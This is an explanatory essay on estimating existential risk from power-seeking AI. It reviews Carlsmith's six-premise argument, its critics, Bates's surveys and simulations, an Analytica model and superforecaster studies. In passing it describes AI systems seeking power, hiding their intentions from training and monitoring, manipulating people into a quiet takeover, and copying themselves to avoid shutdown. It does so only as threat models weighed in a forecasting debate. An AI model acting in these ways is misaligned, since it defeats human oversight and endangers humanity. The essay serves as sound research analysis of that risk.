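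Cautious answers understate the risk by a factor of more than four in the top row and overstate it by a factor of more than five in the bottom row. A critic who says that caution has made the estimate too low is therefore relying on the view that most of the premises about AI deserve high probabilities. Someone who agreed with Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty would expect caution to have made the estimate too high.

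Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a slightly lower probability than his six-premise version, which suggests that the longer chain did not pull his answer down. This is weak evidence, because he wrote the shorter version with the first answer in mind. He also warned that a short argument can hide steps that must all happen, and considered splitting his premises further to make such steps explicit.

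He had two more general doubts that point towards a lower estimate. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. Also, the people he discussed AI with most were his friends and colleagues, most of whom were in that group because they worried about it.

### Is catastrophe or safety the narrow target?

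A model of AI risk is conjunctive if catastrophe requires every step to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several routes is enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought this figure much too low, and put his own estimate above 77%. He argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, so an argument for survival should be the conjunctive one.

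Soares (2022) developed this point in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that only a narrow path avoids them, in reply to people who said his view made catastrophe the narrow target. He wrote that avoiding ruin requires a workable plan for deploying AGI without the world being destroyed, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that function well enough to use that solution. A failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, without counting deliberate misuse, and warned against overestimating how competently humanity would respond.

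Soares called this a simplified version of his views and did not give a probability for each requirement. If there were three requirements, and each had a 46% chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, the chance of survival would be just under 10%. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on extreme pessimism about any single requirement, but it does depend on all of them being necessary.

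Lifland made a related complaint in his October 2022 review. Carlsmith's premises prompt readers to ask how a catastrophe might be avoided, but Lifland thought readers should ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. He compared this to how good board game players think about which positions would make them confident of winning. In one such state of the world, the major developers have agreed to slow down, aligned systems that fall short of the APS definition monitor for dangerous ones, and researchers have time to work on alignment.

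He agreed that the two ways of asking should give the same answer, but expected Carlsmith's to produce lower estimates in practice. Readers of the six premises tend to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. They find it harder to keep in mind that safety might require every developer, including later ones, to avoid deploying such a system. Suppose there are twenty developers and each has a 95% chance of avoiding it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. If they all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, it is 5%. A reader who pictures one developer would estimate 5% in both cases.

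Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future was too broad a subject for his report, which would then have to cover misuse, disappointing futures and disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that one could study which states are stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal.

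Carlsmith's chain can accommodate part of both critics' disagreement with him. The premises require only that "some" deployed systems seek power, and they count the total damage, so many developers and systems can contribute to each step. Lifland used all six premises and still reached 30%. Soares expected large but correctable failures to occur only within a narrow range of AI capability, which implies a high probability of disempowerment once a system has caused enormous damage. He gave 95% to the last premise of the short version, which covers the whole path from deployment to catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave it 20%. The chain allows either number, and choosing between them requires a view on how AI systems would fail and whether people could stop them.

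### What a survey adds to the problem

A commenter on *'Dissolving' AI Risk* thought that Bates's survey worsened the bias of a conjunctive model. Someone who spends months on a report can learn about the multiple-stage fallacy and try to correct for it. But among dozens of volunteers, some will stay close to 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and others won't fully assume that the earlier steps hold even when the question tells them to. Bates's procedure combines their answers with everyone else's, so one answer that is too low lowers every product that includes it.

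A model that multiplies six probabilities can produce a small number without using any facts about AI. The simulation that multiplies six random numbers between 10% and 90% gives an average of 1.6%. With three such numbers the average would be 12.5%, and with one it would be 50%.

Bates's respondents did better than random guessing. Their answers don't clearly show that people become too cautious when they answer in steps. Their direct estimate of the overall risk was 23.2%. This was higher than the 18.7% implied by their six answers, as the objection predicts, but lower than the 29.9% implied when the extra question on misuse is left out.

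The commenter didn't recommend simply switching to a disjunctive survey, which would probably give a much higher figure and be just as misleading. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this opposite error. Suppose someone lists ten mutually exclusive routes to a disaster and gives each 5%, for a total of 50%. If each route really deserved 1%, the total would be 10%. Small numbers feel safe to give, but overestimates add up across routes just as underestimates compound across steps that are multiplied together.

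The commenter proposed writing down several models with different structures, asking people how well each describes AI risk, running the simulation on each, and averaging the results, weighted by those ratings. This might cancel some of the biases. The commenter wasn't enthusiastic even about this, because eliciting the probabilities carefully would still be hard.

### Replies from Bates and Karnofsky

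Bates agreed that uncertainty about structure mattered and said it would need an essay of its own. He doubted that a more disjunctive model would necessarily raise the figure the Future Fund wanted. For example, if the additional routes made it easier for people to misuse AI deliberately, loss of control might account for a smaller share of the total danger. The commenter, who had meant only takeovers caused by misalignment, still disagreed. Bates accepted that some of his sentences had claimed too much and said he would limit them to catastrophes "of this particular kind".

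He also argued that people who preferred disjunctive models should publish one with numbers. He said conjunctive models were not inherently biased, because sometimes it is right to multiply probabilities and sometimes to add them. If Carlsmith's chain is wrong, that is because it doesn't match how the world works.

The commenters suggested reasons why nobody had published such a model. People who see many routes to disaster may be less likely to write their argument as a list of steps to multiply. The routes also overlap, so an author can't treat them as independent and would need the probability of each one given the others. Bates's request for a model is reasonable, since readers can't check one that hasn't been published, but the lack of a rival doesn't make the published chain accurate. Bates hoped that the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project would multiply and add probabilities where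 appropriate, but by the time of his follow-up essay he believed that it had shut down.

Bates ran his own test of a shorter chain by merging the six steps into four. He reasoned that the loss of human control and a bad outcome for humanity might be too closely linked to count as separate steps, and that any AGI someone deploys might also find a way to reach powerful resources. A simulated forecast could then contain at most four low draws, so the most extreme results, around one in a million, disappeared, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed.

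This test can't resolve the critics' objection because Bates multiplied the answers people had already given to separate questions, so any excessive caution in those answers remained in the merged steps. To find out whether shorter chains produce higher estimates, he would have needed to randomly assign people to answer either four questions or six.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagreed with the pessimists for a different reason. He argued that survival need not require a long list of successes. If any one of several safeguards would be enough, each added safeguard makes survival more likely. Carlsmith's report mentions several candidates, including training systems hard against visible power-seeking, limiting their capabilities, using other AI systems for defence, and banning dangerous uses after smaller failures. If four independent safeguards each had a 30% chance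 of being enough, the chance that at least one would work is 76%. However, the same problem could defeat several of them. An AI that hid its intentions well could get past training and monitoring, and might cause none of the smaller failures that would lead to a ban.

Whether safety or catastrophe is the narrow target depends on two questions that the choice of format cannot settle. The first is whether a single failure can be fatal before people can correct it. If so, every additional developer adds danger, and Soares's list of requirements is closer to the truth. The second is whether one success can protect everyone, for instance because a cheap alignment method spreads quickly or aligned systems can defend against misaligned ones. If so, Karnofsky's position is stronger. Carlsmith gave some weight to both possibilities, which partly explains his middling answers.

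### Bates's race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates returned to the argument's structure in a follow-up essay, which he entered in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. He argued that people who modelled AI risk spent too much effort refining probabilities and too little examining how the steps fitted together. He cited Soares's post as a good example of the criticism he wanted, though he regretted that it had no numbers. He then changed one assumption in Carlsmith's chain.

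Carlsmith's chain contains no dates except the 2070 deadline. Bates compared it to a one-person hurdles race in which the runner destroys humanity on reaching the finish. The calculation gives the chance that the runner clears every hurdle, but it leaves out rivals who might finish first. For example, if researchers solved alignment in 2045, they would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 2060.

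His model gives every event a probability and every gap between events a length of time. It has three runners:

1. Out-of-control AI follows Carlsmith's steps. Bates assumed that somebody invents AGI before 2070, so this runner always clears the first hurdle.
2. Alignment ends the danger completely when researchers find a solution. It covers worlds where alignment is hard but possible. The first runner's own alignment step covers worlds where it is so easy that no special effort is needed.
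3. Unrelated catastrophe covers other disasters. A totalitarian government could take permanent control at any time from now on, while events such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic matter only after the invention of AGI, since an earlier one would prevent it. This runner also includes a single check for whether people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

The computer works out when each runner finishes and records the winner, then repeats this thousands of times. Bates took most of the inputs from his 2022 survey and the risks of unrelated disasters from published estimates. He fixed the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps at its average, so that nobody could attribute the result to the sampling method of his first essay. Only the timings varied, and he drew these at random from the respondents' answers. If a respondent gave no date for alignment, Bates assumed they thought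 it impossible.

The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060. About 20% of the respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, although the medians alone suggest that alignment would come a few years too late. The share was 65% among those who thought alignment possible within the next century.

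The survey answers gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI with Carlsmith's structure and 6.7% with the race, about a third lower. Part of the drop comes from runs in which a nuclear war or a totalitarian government ended the race before AI could. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Bates calculated that each year of delay added about 0.1% to the chance of a good future, but had little confidence in that figure.

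He didn't claim that his model was better than Carlsmith's in every way. It treats alignment as a single event and assumes that researchers need time, when the real constraint might be money or expertise. Because it makes specific claims about dates, he thought it risked being "simple, compelling and wrong". He also tried a version in which researchers could prevent catastrophe by inventing a reliable test for misalignment before anyone exposed an AI to high-risk situations. The risk fell considerably further, but he left this version out of his main results because he didn't trust his knowledge of alignment enough.

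The fall to 6.7% shows that a change of structure can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but this change could only lower it. Bates kept Carlsmith's steps and their probabilities and added other runners that could finish before the AI, without adding any new route by which a misaligned AI could win. Soares objected that the chain leaves out or undercounts ways to fail, and Bates's model can't test that objection because it adds only ways to avoid failure.

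The size of the fall is also uncertain. Bates sampled dates the same way he had sampled probabilities in his first essay, so one run could combine an optimist's early date for alignment with another respondent's late date for catastrophe. Some respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution when they judged how hard alignment would be. Carlsmith did, since he mentioned the fifty years available for research when he explained his 40%. Subtracting the chance of a solution again, as the race does, would count that chance twice.

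Finally, Bates's model removes all danger from out-of-control AI on the day somebody solves alignment. Lifland's point about the number of developers applies here, because a careless developer could ignore a solution that was expensive or slowed its systems down. Some of the catastrophes that the model prevents would then still happen.

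## The 2023 Analytica model and its account of the falling median

Bates had hoped that the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project would replace his numbers, and later believed that it had shut down. However, in August 2023 Martin, Chrisman and Englander published *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which included a version of Carlsmith's chain from the project that anyone could run in a web browser. Like Bates, they found that adding uncertainty lowered the median, but they argued that this doesn't make the risk any lower.

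They built the model in Analytica, a visual modelling program in which arrows show which quantities feed into which others. Lonnie Chrisman is chief technology officer of Lumina, which makes the program. Users enter their own probabilities for the six premises and can compare the results with those of Carlsmith and his reviewers. The three hoped that a shared model would help people on different sides of the debate see where they disagreed. They pointed to an earlier model of what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, after which 20 of 22 quarrelling organisations agreed on a plan.

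### Fitting a curve to each premise

Bates drew only answers that somebody had given. Martin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, the logit-normal distribution, to the reviewers' answers on each premise and drew from the curve. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% has a logit of 0, 90% a logit of 2.2 and 10% a logit of −2.2. A probability is logit-normal if its logit follows a bell curve. Any logit converts back to a probability between 0% and 100%, so the simulation never draws an impossible value.

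The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the reviewers' answers on one premise to logits and calculate their variance.
2. Draw a bell curve with that variance, centred on the logit of the median answer.
3. Do the same for the other five premises.
4. Draw one value from each curve independently, convert the six values back to probabilities, multiply them, and repeat many times.

A single extreme answer can make a curve much wider. The ten plain-number answers on alignment difficulty have a median of 57.5%, and their logits have a standard deviation of about 2.5. One standard deviation either side of the median gives a range of 10% to 94%. Without Thorstad's answer of 0.1%, the standard deviation is about 1.1, and the range, still centred on 57.5%, is 31% to 80%.

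### From 9.15% to less than 1%

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the median among the reviewers as 9.15%. This is probably the product of the median answers to the six questions. Before Levinstein's review, those medians were 65%, 80%, 50%, 63%, 64% and 87.5%, which multiply to 9.2%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then taking the median gives a much lower figure, 2.9% for the eight complete sets of answers in Carlsmith's spreadsheet before Levinstein's review and 3.5% with Levinstein's included.

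With the fitted curves, half of the simulated products are below 1%. The 9.15% is the product when all six premises take their middle values, which almost never happens in a run. In about 65% of runs, at least one of the six draws is a standard deviation or more below the middle of its curve. As in Bates's simulation, a low draw reduces the product by more than a high draw can raise it.

In one passage of the article, 10% of the products exceed 17% and 5% exceed 27%. In another, 10% exceed 15%. Martin and colleagues read these figures off two different graphs and don't explain the difference, which may come from random sampling or from different settings. The difference doesn't affect their argument, but it shows that the upper end of the curve is only approximate.

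They also describe the curve as the chance that "an expert" would reach a given conclusion, which is misleading because the draws come from six independent curves. Of the twelve reviewers, a third gave an overall estimate below 1% and a quarter gave one above 27%, whereas half of the simulated products are below 1% and only 5% are above 27%. Independent draws lose the consistent pessimism of someone like Kokotajlo, just as Bates's mixing of respondents did.

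### Widening the uncertainty around Carlsmith's numbers

To separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the reviewers' opinions, Martin and colleagues went back to Carlsmith's own six probabilities. They centred a probability distribution on each, gave all six the same variance in logits, and increased that variance step by step from zero.

At zero uncertainty, the result is Carlsmith's 5%. As the distributions widen, the median product falls to about 0.75% at the edge of the graph and continues to fall beyond it. The 75th percentile eventually falls too, while the mean barely changes.

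If the median were the risk, people could make the world safer by becoming less sure of their beliefs, and research that reduced their uncertainty would make it more dangerous. Martin and colleagues called this a paradox and resolved it with a rearrangement of the definition of covariance. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y).

E means the average over all runs. The covariance, which mixing removed from Bates's survey answers, is the average of (x − E[x])(y − E[y]). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y], and moving the second term to the other side gives the identity.

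When the draws are independent, the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product of the first two premises equals the product of their means. The same step applies to that product and the third premise, and so on through all six. More uncertainty therefore leaves the mean of the final product unchanged as long as it leaves the mean of each premise unchanged, but it can still change the median.

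The mean still fell slightly in the sweep because Martin and colleagues had fixed the median of each premise instead of its mean. A draw from a curve centred on 95% can land far below 95% but at most five points above it, so widening that curve lowers its mean. Widening a curve centred on 40% raises its mean slightly. Four of Carlsmith's premises are above 50% and two are below, and the decreases in their means outweigh the increases. With unlimited spread, every draw would be close to either 0% or 100% with equal chance, and the mean product would approach one in 64, or 1.6%. When Martin and colleagues fixed the means instead, the mean product stayed constant and the graph of the median looked the same.

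They claimed too broadly that added uncertainty lowers the median of a product whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose each of six independent premises has a 95% chance of warranting a probability of 100% and a 5% chance of warranting 0%. The product of the averages is 73.5%, but 73.5% of the runs give 100%, so the median is 100%, above the mean. The claim does hold for the curves they fitted to Carlsmith's numbers.

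### If the premises rise and fall together

The model treats the premises as independent, although Martin and colleagues wrote that the covariances are probably not zero. Positive covariance would raise the mean of the product. If two premises are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 30% or 90%, the mean product is 36% when they are independent. If they are always high or low together, the covariance is 0.09 and the mean product is 45%. With six such premises, the mean product is 4.7% if they are independent and 26.6% if they are all high or low together.

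Perfect correlation would also stop the median from falling in the sweep. If each run took the same position on all six curves, such as the 20th percentile of each, the middle run would have every premise at its median. The median product would then stay at 5% however wide the curves were. The mean would rise towards 50%, because with unlimited spread about half of the runs would have all six premises close to 100%. Whether wider uncertainty lowers the median or raises the mean therefore depends on an assumption about correlation that the reviewers' numbers only partly support. For the nine reviewers who answered every question, mixing their answers roughly halves the average product.

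Martin and colleagues still found the spread useful because it indicates how far new information might move someone's estimate before they have to make a decision. At that point, they can reduce the distribution to its mean.

### Reversing the chain

The median risk rises instead of falling if survival, rather than catastrophe, requires six things to happen. If the six premises in the earlier chain, each at 30% or 90%, are successes that humanity needs in order to survive, the chance of survival has a mean of 4.7% and a median of 2.0%. The risk of catastrophe then has a mean of 95.3% and a median of 98.0%.

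| What needs all six steps | Risk with every step at 60% | Mean risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 4.7% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Survival | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% |

Uncertainty puts the median risk below the mean in the first row and above it in the second. Carlsmith's sweep would reverse in the same way if his six probabilities described requirements for survival. The risk would start at 95%, and the same widening of uncertainty would raise the median to 99.25%. The shift therefore depends on which outcome the modeller writes as a chain of requirements, not on any fact about AI.

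Rewording the premises doesn't reverse the effect. A modeller could write that humanity is safe if at least one of Carlsmith's six steps fails, and replace each probability with one minus itself, but the median risk would stay the same because the calculation is the same. The effect reverses only if the modeller claims that survival has several requirements that must all be met, a claim Soares and Carlsmith disagree about.

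Chrisman traced the idea to a post by Michael Cohen, who argued that catastrophe would happen by default unless certain things prevented it. In Cohen's version, any one of these would be enough, so Chrisman expected the reversal to appear only if someone added requirements that all had to be met. In Chrisman's comment on the post, both the mean and the median shift with uncertainty, but in the 2023 article the mean stays constant, which is correct for independent premises.

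Martin and colleagues thought modellers should treat the choice of framing as uncertain too, and suggested comparing Carlsmith's chain with one in which success requires several steps. They also sketched a shorter chain of three questions: when AGI arrives, how hard alignment is, and how likely a takeover is if the AGI is misaligned. The published model contains neither alternative.

### Why the Fermi paradox is different

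Bates borrowed his method from research in which added uncertainty does change the answer. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a simplified example in which the chance of a civilisation arising around any one star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when the researchers drew each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies were empty.

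The draws are independent and each factor still averages 0.1, so by the same covariance identity the average number of civilisations is still 100. But the paradox concerns the chance that there are none. If the expected number is N, that chance is about e⁻ᴺ, which is practically zero when N is 100 and almost one when N is far below 1. A few runs with an enormous N keep the average at 100, even though many runs have a tiny N and therefore a high chance of no civilisations.

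The researchers' full model shows the same pattern. Lumina rebuilt it in Analytica for *Where is everybody?* and got an average of 27.8 million detectable civilisations, a median of 1.8, and a 48% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With point estimates, the rebuilt model gave 2,000 civilisations and practically no chance that we are alone.

Multiplying the probabilities in Carlsmith's chain gives the probability of one event, not a count, so the mean is the right summary, as Bates's critics had argued. Martin and colleagues explained the difference from the Fermi question in terms of quantiles. Uncertainty increases the share of a distribution that lies below one civilisation, the quantity that matters for the Fermi question, but it does not change the mean, which is what matters for the question about catastrophe.

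Suppose that 100 planets each face an independent 5% risk from AI. The chance that all of them survive is 0.6%. Now suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that AI is harmless everywhere and a 10% chance that every planet faces a 50% risk. The average risk is still 5%, but the chance that all 100 survive is 90%. A single planet has a 95% chance of survival in both cases. Humanity is in the position of the single planet, so uncertainty about the probability doesn't lower the risk.

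### Weighing the chain against outside views

Carlsmith's chain is an inside view, an estimate that works through the steps by which an event would happen. An outside view looks instead at how similar predictions or situations have turned out. Martin and colleagues worried that a detailed chain might be unreliable in ways that its own inputs could not show, so they let users add outside views and weigh them against it. They discussed five comparisons:

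| Comparison | Main consideration | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A second intelligent species | Humans drove out less capable animals, and AI might do the same to humans | Raises it |
| Past warnings of catastrophe | Even well-argued warnings have often been wrong | Lowers it |
| Claims that this century is uniquely important | Any given century is unlikely to be the decisive one, but today's rapid growth cannot last for long | Could do either |
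| Long-range forecasting | Forecasters who get no feedback have little chance to correct their methods | Lowers it |
| Forecasts about new technologies | People often overestimate how much a technology will change the world | Lowers it |

One reason for the second entry is what the article calls "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how strongly other people will react to a threat. A warning usually means that something will happen unless people act, and readers who take it as a forecast overlook the possibility that people will act. The Cold War rivals, for example, avoided nuclear war despite their deep hostility.

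These comparisons appear in the model's diagram as notes and don't feed into the calculation. Users enter a number between 0 and 1 for how much risk they think the comparisons imply. They then choose how many times more weight the six-premise chain should get than the outside view. Within the chain, they can give some reviewers more weight than others.

Suppose the chain gives 5%, the user thinks the outside view implies 20%, and the chain gets three times the weight. If the model takes a weighted average, the combined estimate is 8.75%. With equal weights it is 12.5%. A user who mistakenly entered the chain's falling median of 0.75% instead of 5% would still get 5.6% at three to one, with 5 percentage points coming from the outside view. So when the chain gives a small number, the final estimate mostly reflects a single judgement about loose historical comparisons. The weighting may also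 count some doubts twice, because a reviewer who distrusts long arguments about the future has probably already given lower answers on the premises. Martin and colleagues presented the weighting as a first attempt at a difficult problem.

### What a workshop found wrong with the premises

One of the three later reported on a workshop about the model with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. By default, the model gave the chain more weight than the outside view, and the participants thought it should get no more. Most of their other criticisms concerned the wording of Carlsmith's premises, which the model used along with the reviewers' numbers.

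They found the fourth premise's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage an odd fit for several kinds of takeover. An AI that seemed aligned might gain power legally because people kept giving it more responsibility. Another might carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. In such cases humanity could lose control without a trillion-dollar disaster. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the total.

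The participants had trouble with the alignment premise too. They took it to mean that alignment is hard enough for at least one misaligned APS system to exist. Careful developers might still have aligned systems, which could help defend against the misaligned ones. Anyone estimating the next two premises therefore has to average over very different worlds, including ones with aligned defenders, ones where early accidents have provoked a strong response, ones where a single system takes over too fast for anyone to react, and ones where every system is misaligned.

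Suppose half of these worlds have aligned defenders and a 20% chance of disempowerment, while the other half have none and an 80% chance. The correct probability for the premise is then 50%. Reviewers who picture only one kind of world will answer 20% or 80%, depending on which they picture, even if they agree about everything else. The fitting procedure would treat the gap between their answers as uncertainty about disempowerment, and the wider curve would lower the median risk.

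Several participants wanted to split the alignment premise into two questions, one about how likely people are to build misaligned systems and one about how hard aligned systems are to build. They also wanted the model to cover in more detail whether developers would detect misalignment before deployment.

They thought "advanced capabilities" was too vague, and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which abilities arrive might also matter. A system that understood its situation before it could plan well might attempt clumsy manipulation that people would notice, which would serve as a warning. A system with dangerous skills but little understanding or planning ability might still cause a single disaster, such as by designing and releasing a biological weapon.

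The timelines premise has a related problem, because most published forecasts concern AGI or "transformative" AI, which researchers define by its effect on the world, and not APS systems. Researchers disagree about which will come first. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while the researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI before APS systems. Someone who adjusts an AGI forecast to estimate when APS systems will arrive may therefore get the direction of the adjustment wrong as well as its size.

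The participants' last concern was that the six-premise argument covers only systems that seek power. Rapid technological or social change might lead to an existential catastrophe without any such system, and no estimate for the premises would include that risk.

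## Superforecasters' answers and the state of the inputs, 2023–2026

The Analytica model took its curves from reviewers Open Philanthropy chose, several of whom worked on AI safety. In October 2023 Carlsmith published a second set of answers to the same six premises, which the forecasting company Good Judgment had collected from 21 superforecasters. Their final overall estimate was 1%, close to Bates's 1.6%. Unlike Bates's figure, theirs is low whichever average is used, because they thought the later premises much less likely than Carlsmith did.

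### How Good Judgment collected the answers

The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment labelled ten participants AI experts and eleven non-experts. In September 2022 each independently answered a survey very similar to the one Carlsmith's earlier reviewers answered. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge each other and change their answers, and some new people joined. After a last round in May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

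The survey's one new question was whether the product of a participant's premise probabilities differed much from the estimate they would have given directly, and it included a description of the multiple-stage fallacy. Participants had less reason than usual to be accurate, because nobody can score a forecast about 2070 for decades.

Carlsmith made a few small corrections to the data. For example, one participant gave two forecasts for each premise, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them.

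### Higher on the first three premises, lower on the last three

The table sets the superforecasters' medians beside the values that Carlsmith gave in 2021.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
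| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Their final medians imply a 42% chance that people can build APS systems, want to, and find alignment hard, twice his 21%. They were more hopeful about high-impact failures, so the cumulative probabilities after that premise are close, at 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimates for the last two premises imply a 38% chance that the damage leads to an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' imply 2%.

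Replacing only the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 1.7%. Using his values for all of the last three premises raises it to 10.3%, about the same as his estimate after his 2022 revision.

Few of the 2022 answers on the catastrophe premise are close to their median of 76.5%. Of the twenty given as plain numbers, nine are 95% or higher and seven are 20% or lower. The median was 96.5% among non-experts and 20% among experts. Groups of ten are too small to draw much from this difference, and some participants may have answered a different question, such as whether humanity would die out. But a gap that wide on a premise about what counts as a catastrophe probably reflects different readings or values as much as different predictions.

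The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. The two can differ without error because the median person on one premise may not be the median person on the next. Discussion raised the overall estimate from 0.3% to 1% but lowered the product from 0.9% to 0.2%. In 2022, most participants' overall answers roughly matched the products of their own premise probabilities, but one gave 5% overall with probabilities that multiply to 0.007%, and another gave 15% with probabilities that multiply to 0.4%.

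The arithmetic mean raised Bates's result from 1.6% to 9.65%. It cannot do as much here:

| How the answers are combined | Carlsmith's reviewers | Superforecasters, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the overall estimates | 2.75% | 0.3% |
| Six medians multiplied | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Arithmetic mean of each person's own product | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| Arithmetic mean after mixing answers from different people | 5.6% | 0.9% |

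The superforecasters' figure varies by a factor of about five depending on the row, but in every row it is between six and eleven times lower than the reviewers', so the two groups did hold different views. The highest summary of the superforecasters' answers is 2.6%, about half of Carlsmith's 5%. It is the arithmetic mean of the 18 overall estimates that are plain numbers.

### A direct question about AGI

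Good Judgment also asked four questions outside the chain. For the first three, the final medians were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The fourth was about the chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI, and the median answer was 6%.

This is nearly the same question as the one in the Future Fund's contest. The fund's own answer was 15%, and persuading the fund to lower it to 6% would have earned only the smaller of the contest's two prizes.

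Dividing the superforecasters' overall 1% by their 80% for timelines gives a risk of 1.25% if APS systems are feasible by 2070, about a fifth of the 6%. The later deadline probably explains part of the gap, since it adds 130 years in which control could be lost. The direct question also was not split into six steps, and it covered any loss of control, including routes that Carlsmith's premises leave out. Good Judgment did not vary these features separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

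The superforecasters' two answers about timelines are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI by then. APS systems could well come first, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap.

### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith wrote that he had not moved his estimates far towards the superforecasters', partly because the arguments in their reviews had not changed his mind much. He was also unsure how far to defer to their numbers without a persuasive argument behind them, particularly on distant questions, where their record is less proven. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

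Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, and gave a general argument for why he had to. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower numbers had to make him less worried, because a person's present estimate should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Suppose he started at 10%, thought there was a 70% chance that the superforecasters would come out lower than him, and would otherwise have gone up to 13%. Lower numbers should then take him to 8.7%. The change should be smaller when the news is less surprising, and Carlsmith thought he would have expected low numbers. He did not publish a new estimate.

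Carlsmith also listed markets and academic economists as outside evidence, since neither group seemed at the time to expect explosive growth from AI. Participants in the workshop on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* had made a similar point about markets. Carlsmith acknowledged that good forecasters might be best at weighing considerations everyone already knows, in which case their written arguments would look unimpressive even if their numbers were right.

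Carlsmith compared himself to the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Those experts had kept their higher estimates after arguing with superforecasters. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. But one participant replied to him that their own group, at least, had hardly argued at all, and that people had put in much less effort than others assumed.

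### Why sceptical and worried forecasters stay apart

The institute's next study gave participants more time, running for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the worried experts. The participants read, forecast and argued, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

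The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. However, one commenter on the study noticed that the worried group began its own summary by saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of the worried position left this out. Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's chain.

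Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the groups to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would become slightly less worried if years of more progress produced no such finding. The researchers expected one of the strongest cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Progress on many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group.

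The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. They differed about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

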